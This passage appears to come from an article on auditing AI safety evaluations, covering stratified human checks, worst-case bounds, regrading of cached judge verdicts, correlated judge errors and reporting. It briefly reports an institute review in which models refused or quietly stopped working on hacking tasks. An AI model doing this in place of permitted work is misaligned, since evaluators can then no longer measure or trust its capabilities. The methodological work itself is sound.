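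Runs also leave the pipeline when the expensive judge dismisses them, and the estimate assumes that all 950 of these were safe. If people read 100 of them and found no failures, the 950 could still include up to 28.

The variance is smallest when the 600 checks are divided in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), which measures how mixed the group's outcomes are. Here that means checking about 490 cleared runs and 110 lost ones. An equal split can waste checks. Choi and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.6 points with an equal split and 2.5 with a split in proportion to group size.

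The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates beforehand, so Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, suggest a small random pilot first. They also explain how to use a prediction for every run, such as one based on the judge's verdict and the run's length, to make the estimate more precise:

estimated rate = average over all runs of [prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of being checked]

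The second term is zero for runs that nobody checked. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided every run had a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

A popular alternative is to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's score. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this method was wrong by up to 24.5 points for one agent and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent. The one-off correction fails because a judge's error rates vary with what it is judging. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They didn't repeat that analysis, and length may not be the cause.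 The difference is still a good reason to check long runs more often and use the weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

The evaluator should also decide on the number of checks in advance, rather than watch the interval as results come in and stop when it seems decisive. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues with up to 3,000 runs, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run contained the true rate at every look only 54% of the time. A *confidence sequence*, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated looks, did so 99.5% of the time.

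### Report worst-case bounds

An auditor can calculate worst-case bounds on the failure rate from the existing verdicts, without any sample. Counting all 500 lost runs as safe gives a rate of 0.5%, and counting them all as failures gives 5.5%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to a 1989 proposal by the economist Charles Manski. The bounds are five percentage points apart because 5% of the runs are missing, and they are hard to dispute because they require no assumption about why the runs are missing.

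The reported 0.53% is based on the assumption that the screening judge was right about all 8,500 runs it cleared. Without that assumption, the upper bound is 90.5%. That isn't a serious estimate, but it shows how much the reported figure depends on the screening judge.

Evidence about the lost runs can narrow the bounds. Suppose the logs show that 250 of the broken runs stopped before the model had generated anything. The evaluator can rerun those 250 without selecting for or against any behaviour. That leaves 250 runs with unknown outcomes and bounds 2.5 points apart.

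Choi and colleagues distinguish worst-case bounds from sampling intervals. After the audit, the evaluator knows of 63 failures, and 8,400 cleared or lost runs remain unread. From the labels alone, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.63% to 84.6%. The sampling interval is much narrower, 1.0% to 2.6%, but it is justified only because the audited transcripts were chosen at random. If staff had picked the shortest cleared runs to save time, only the wide range would be justified.

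### Look for impossible verdict counts

Some faults are visible in the totals, such as the impossible count of zero wrong answers from the script that recorded INCORRECT as correct. Li, Fan and Zhuang saw the measured effect of their alterations become exactly zero after they repaired another bug. The repaired scorer retrieved only the model's most probable tokens, which didn't include the answers it needed. Because the repair caused the new fault, it makes sense to repeat the counts and rerun the known positives after every fix.

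In the example, the first-stage judge escalates about one run in ten. If it escalated none of 500 runs in one risk category, chance could not plausibly explain it, and someone should check whether the judge received those runs in a readable form. A zero is harder to interpret in a small category. Garware and Zisad report 0% accuracy on three attack types, but each type in their data had only one to eight examples. A model that is right three quarters of the time would score zero 25% of the time on one example and about once in 65,000 tries on eight.

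Counts of messages and tool calls can reveal problems that the verdicts don't show. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described a review of 6,390 transcripts from hacking tests. Nine models had each made ten attempts at 71 tasks, so no run was missing. But about 30% of one model's transcripts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those were refusals. The model usually entered them through the answer-submission tool, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore counted refusals as inability, and the institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

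The institute found this by plotting the length of the transcripts, which required no judge. It also read a sample by hand, searched for fixed phrases and had a language model label individual messages. These methods complemented one another, because a search for "I can't" would miss the models that never refused outright but gradually stopped working and began asking the user for help.

### Regrade a random share of the cached verdicts

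Suppose 4,000 of the example's verdicts came from a cache. The evaluator draws 200 of them at random and has the current judge grade each one twice, with the cache switched off. The evaluator needs two fresh gradings because a judge sometimes gives different verdicts on identical prompts, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found. If the fresh verdicts differ from each other on six runs and from the stored verdicts on seven, there is no sign that the judge has changed. If they differ from the stored verdicts on 25, the evaluator should regrade everything.

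A small sample is good for detecting large changes in a judge, but poor for ruling out a few hidden failures. If none of the 200 changes from "safe" to "unsafe", the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at 1.5%, or up to 60 hidden failures among the 4,000, which is more than the 50 failures in the original result.

### What the audit can miss

Known positives cover only the failures somebody has imagined. Li, Fan and Zhuang raise this objection to planting faults in general, and instead recorded the faults they encountered. Planted failures can also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) planted errors in correct answers to database questions. Checks that used a judge stopped 70% to 90% of them, depending on the type of error, but the same system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced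 itself. The higher figures also overstate how well the checks detect planted errors, because the system already stopped more than a third of the answers before the errors were planted.

The random samples can only include runs that exist. If a selection rule left out an item, or greedy decoding made an answer impossible, no transcript will show it. The evaluator has to run a random selection of the omitted items in the first case, and repeat some items with ordinary sampling in the second.

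The reviewers may also miss the same failures as the judges, especially if the reviewer is another model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families, or giving them different prompts, didn't remove the overlap.

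People who read whole conversations can find many problems that an automated judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an automated judge with an exhaustive human review of a customer-facing agent. In one batch, the reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, of which the judge had caught two. With only nine problems, the judge's true recall could be anywhere from 6% to 55%, but later batches also showed low recall.

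Human reviewers also make mistakes, and these have a large effect in an audit. If the readers in the example recognised only half of the failures, the samples would really contain 6 and 20 failures, and the estimated rate would be 2.5% instead of 1.5%. The sampling interval doesn't include this uncertainty. An evaluator can measure the share of failures that reviewers miss by mixing known positives into the transcripts they read. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the automated verdict and the researcher's expected result from reviewers. They also recommend rechecking the automated search whenever its model changes.

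### What to publish

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions that anyone who uses a language model as a judge should answer in public. Several are relevant to lost failures:

- Which version of the judge did the evaluator use, and when?
- How did the evaluator turn the judge's output into a final score, and why in that way?
- Are there results for separate groups as well as the average?
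- What are the limitations, including anything left out of the analysis?
- If the system stays in use, how will the evaluator maintain or retire it?

The 45 questions are a good basis, but an evaluator could answer all of them without saying how many planned runs never got a verdict. A safety evaluation should also report how many runs left the pipeline at each exit, how many each judge received, and the results of the known positives and random checks. The evaluator in the example could report all of this in a short table.

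Some studies already publish part of it. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk, gives a separate denominator for each measure and reports that it excluded under 3% of the samples for every model. Foster and colleagues list blank answers by model, and acknowledge that they can't tell from their records why Claude Fable 5 returned six of them. An evaluator can avoid that problem by storing the reason for each loss when it happens. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that logs also contain the grader's input, instructions and decision. Nobody can repeat the grading without these.

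The UK AI Security Institute asks evaluators to report their integrity checks alongside their results. Its own reporting shows why those checks need to be described in detail. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute's short summary of the review, mentions one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts and another that triggered policy warnings in 30%. In the full review, both figures describe the same model. The summary omits a different model, which refused in at least 30% of its attempts.

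### Which steps cost least

Listing the exits, reconciling the counts, calculating the bounds and looking for impossible totals need no model calls. Tests with stubs cost almost nothing. Known positives take time to write, but the evaluator can reuse them after every change to the pipeline. Regrading 200 short answers twice would cost about $5 at the Jev study's GPT-6 price of $12 per 1,000 verdicts. Long agent transcripts would cost more.

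Reading transcripts is the most time-consuming step. At ten minutes each, 600 would take 100 hours. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have a model search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, so searching 600 would cost about £200 per question. The institute only spot-checked the model's labels and says a statistical check would have been better.

Calibrating a judge with human labels and then relying on its corrected verdicts seldom takes fewer labels than having people check a random sample directly. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model on each of two benchmarks. Calibration saved labels in six pairings on one benchmark and in none on the other.

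An evaluator with only a few hours should read the lost runs first. At the rates in the example, a sample of 20 lost runs has an 88% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 11% for 20 cleared runs.
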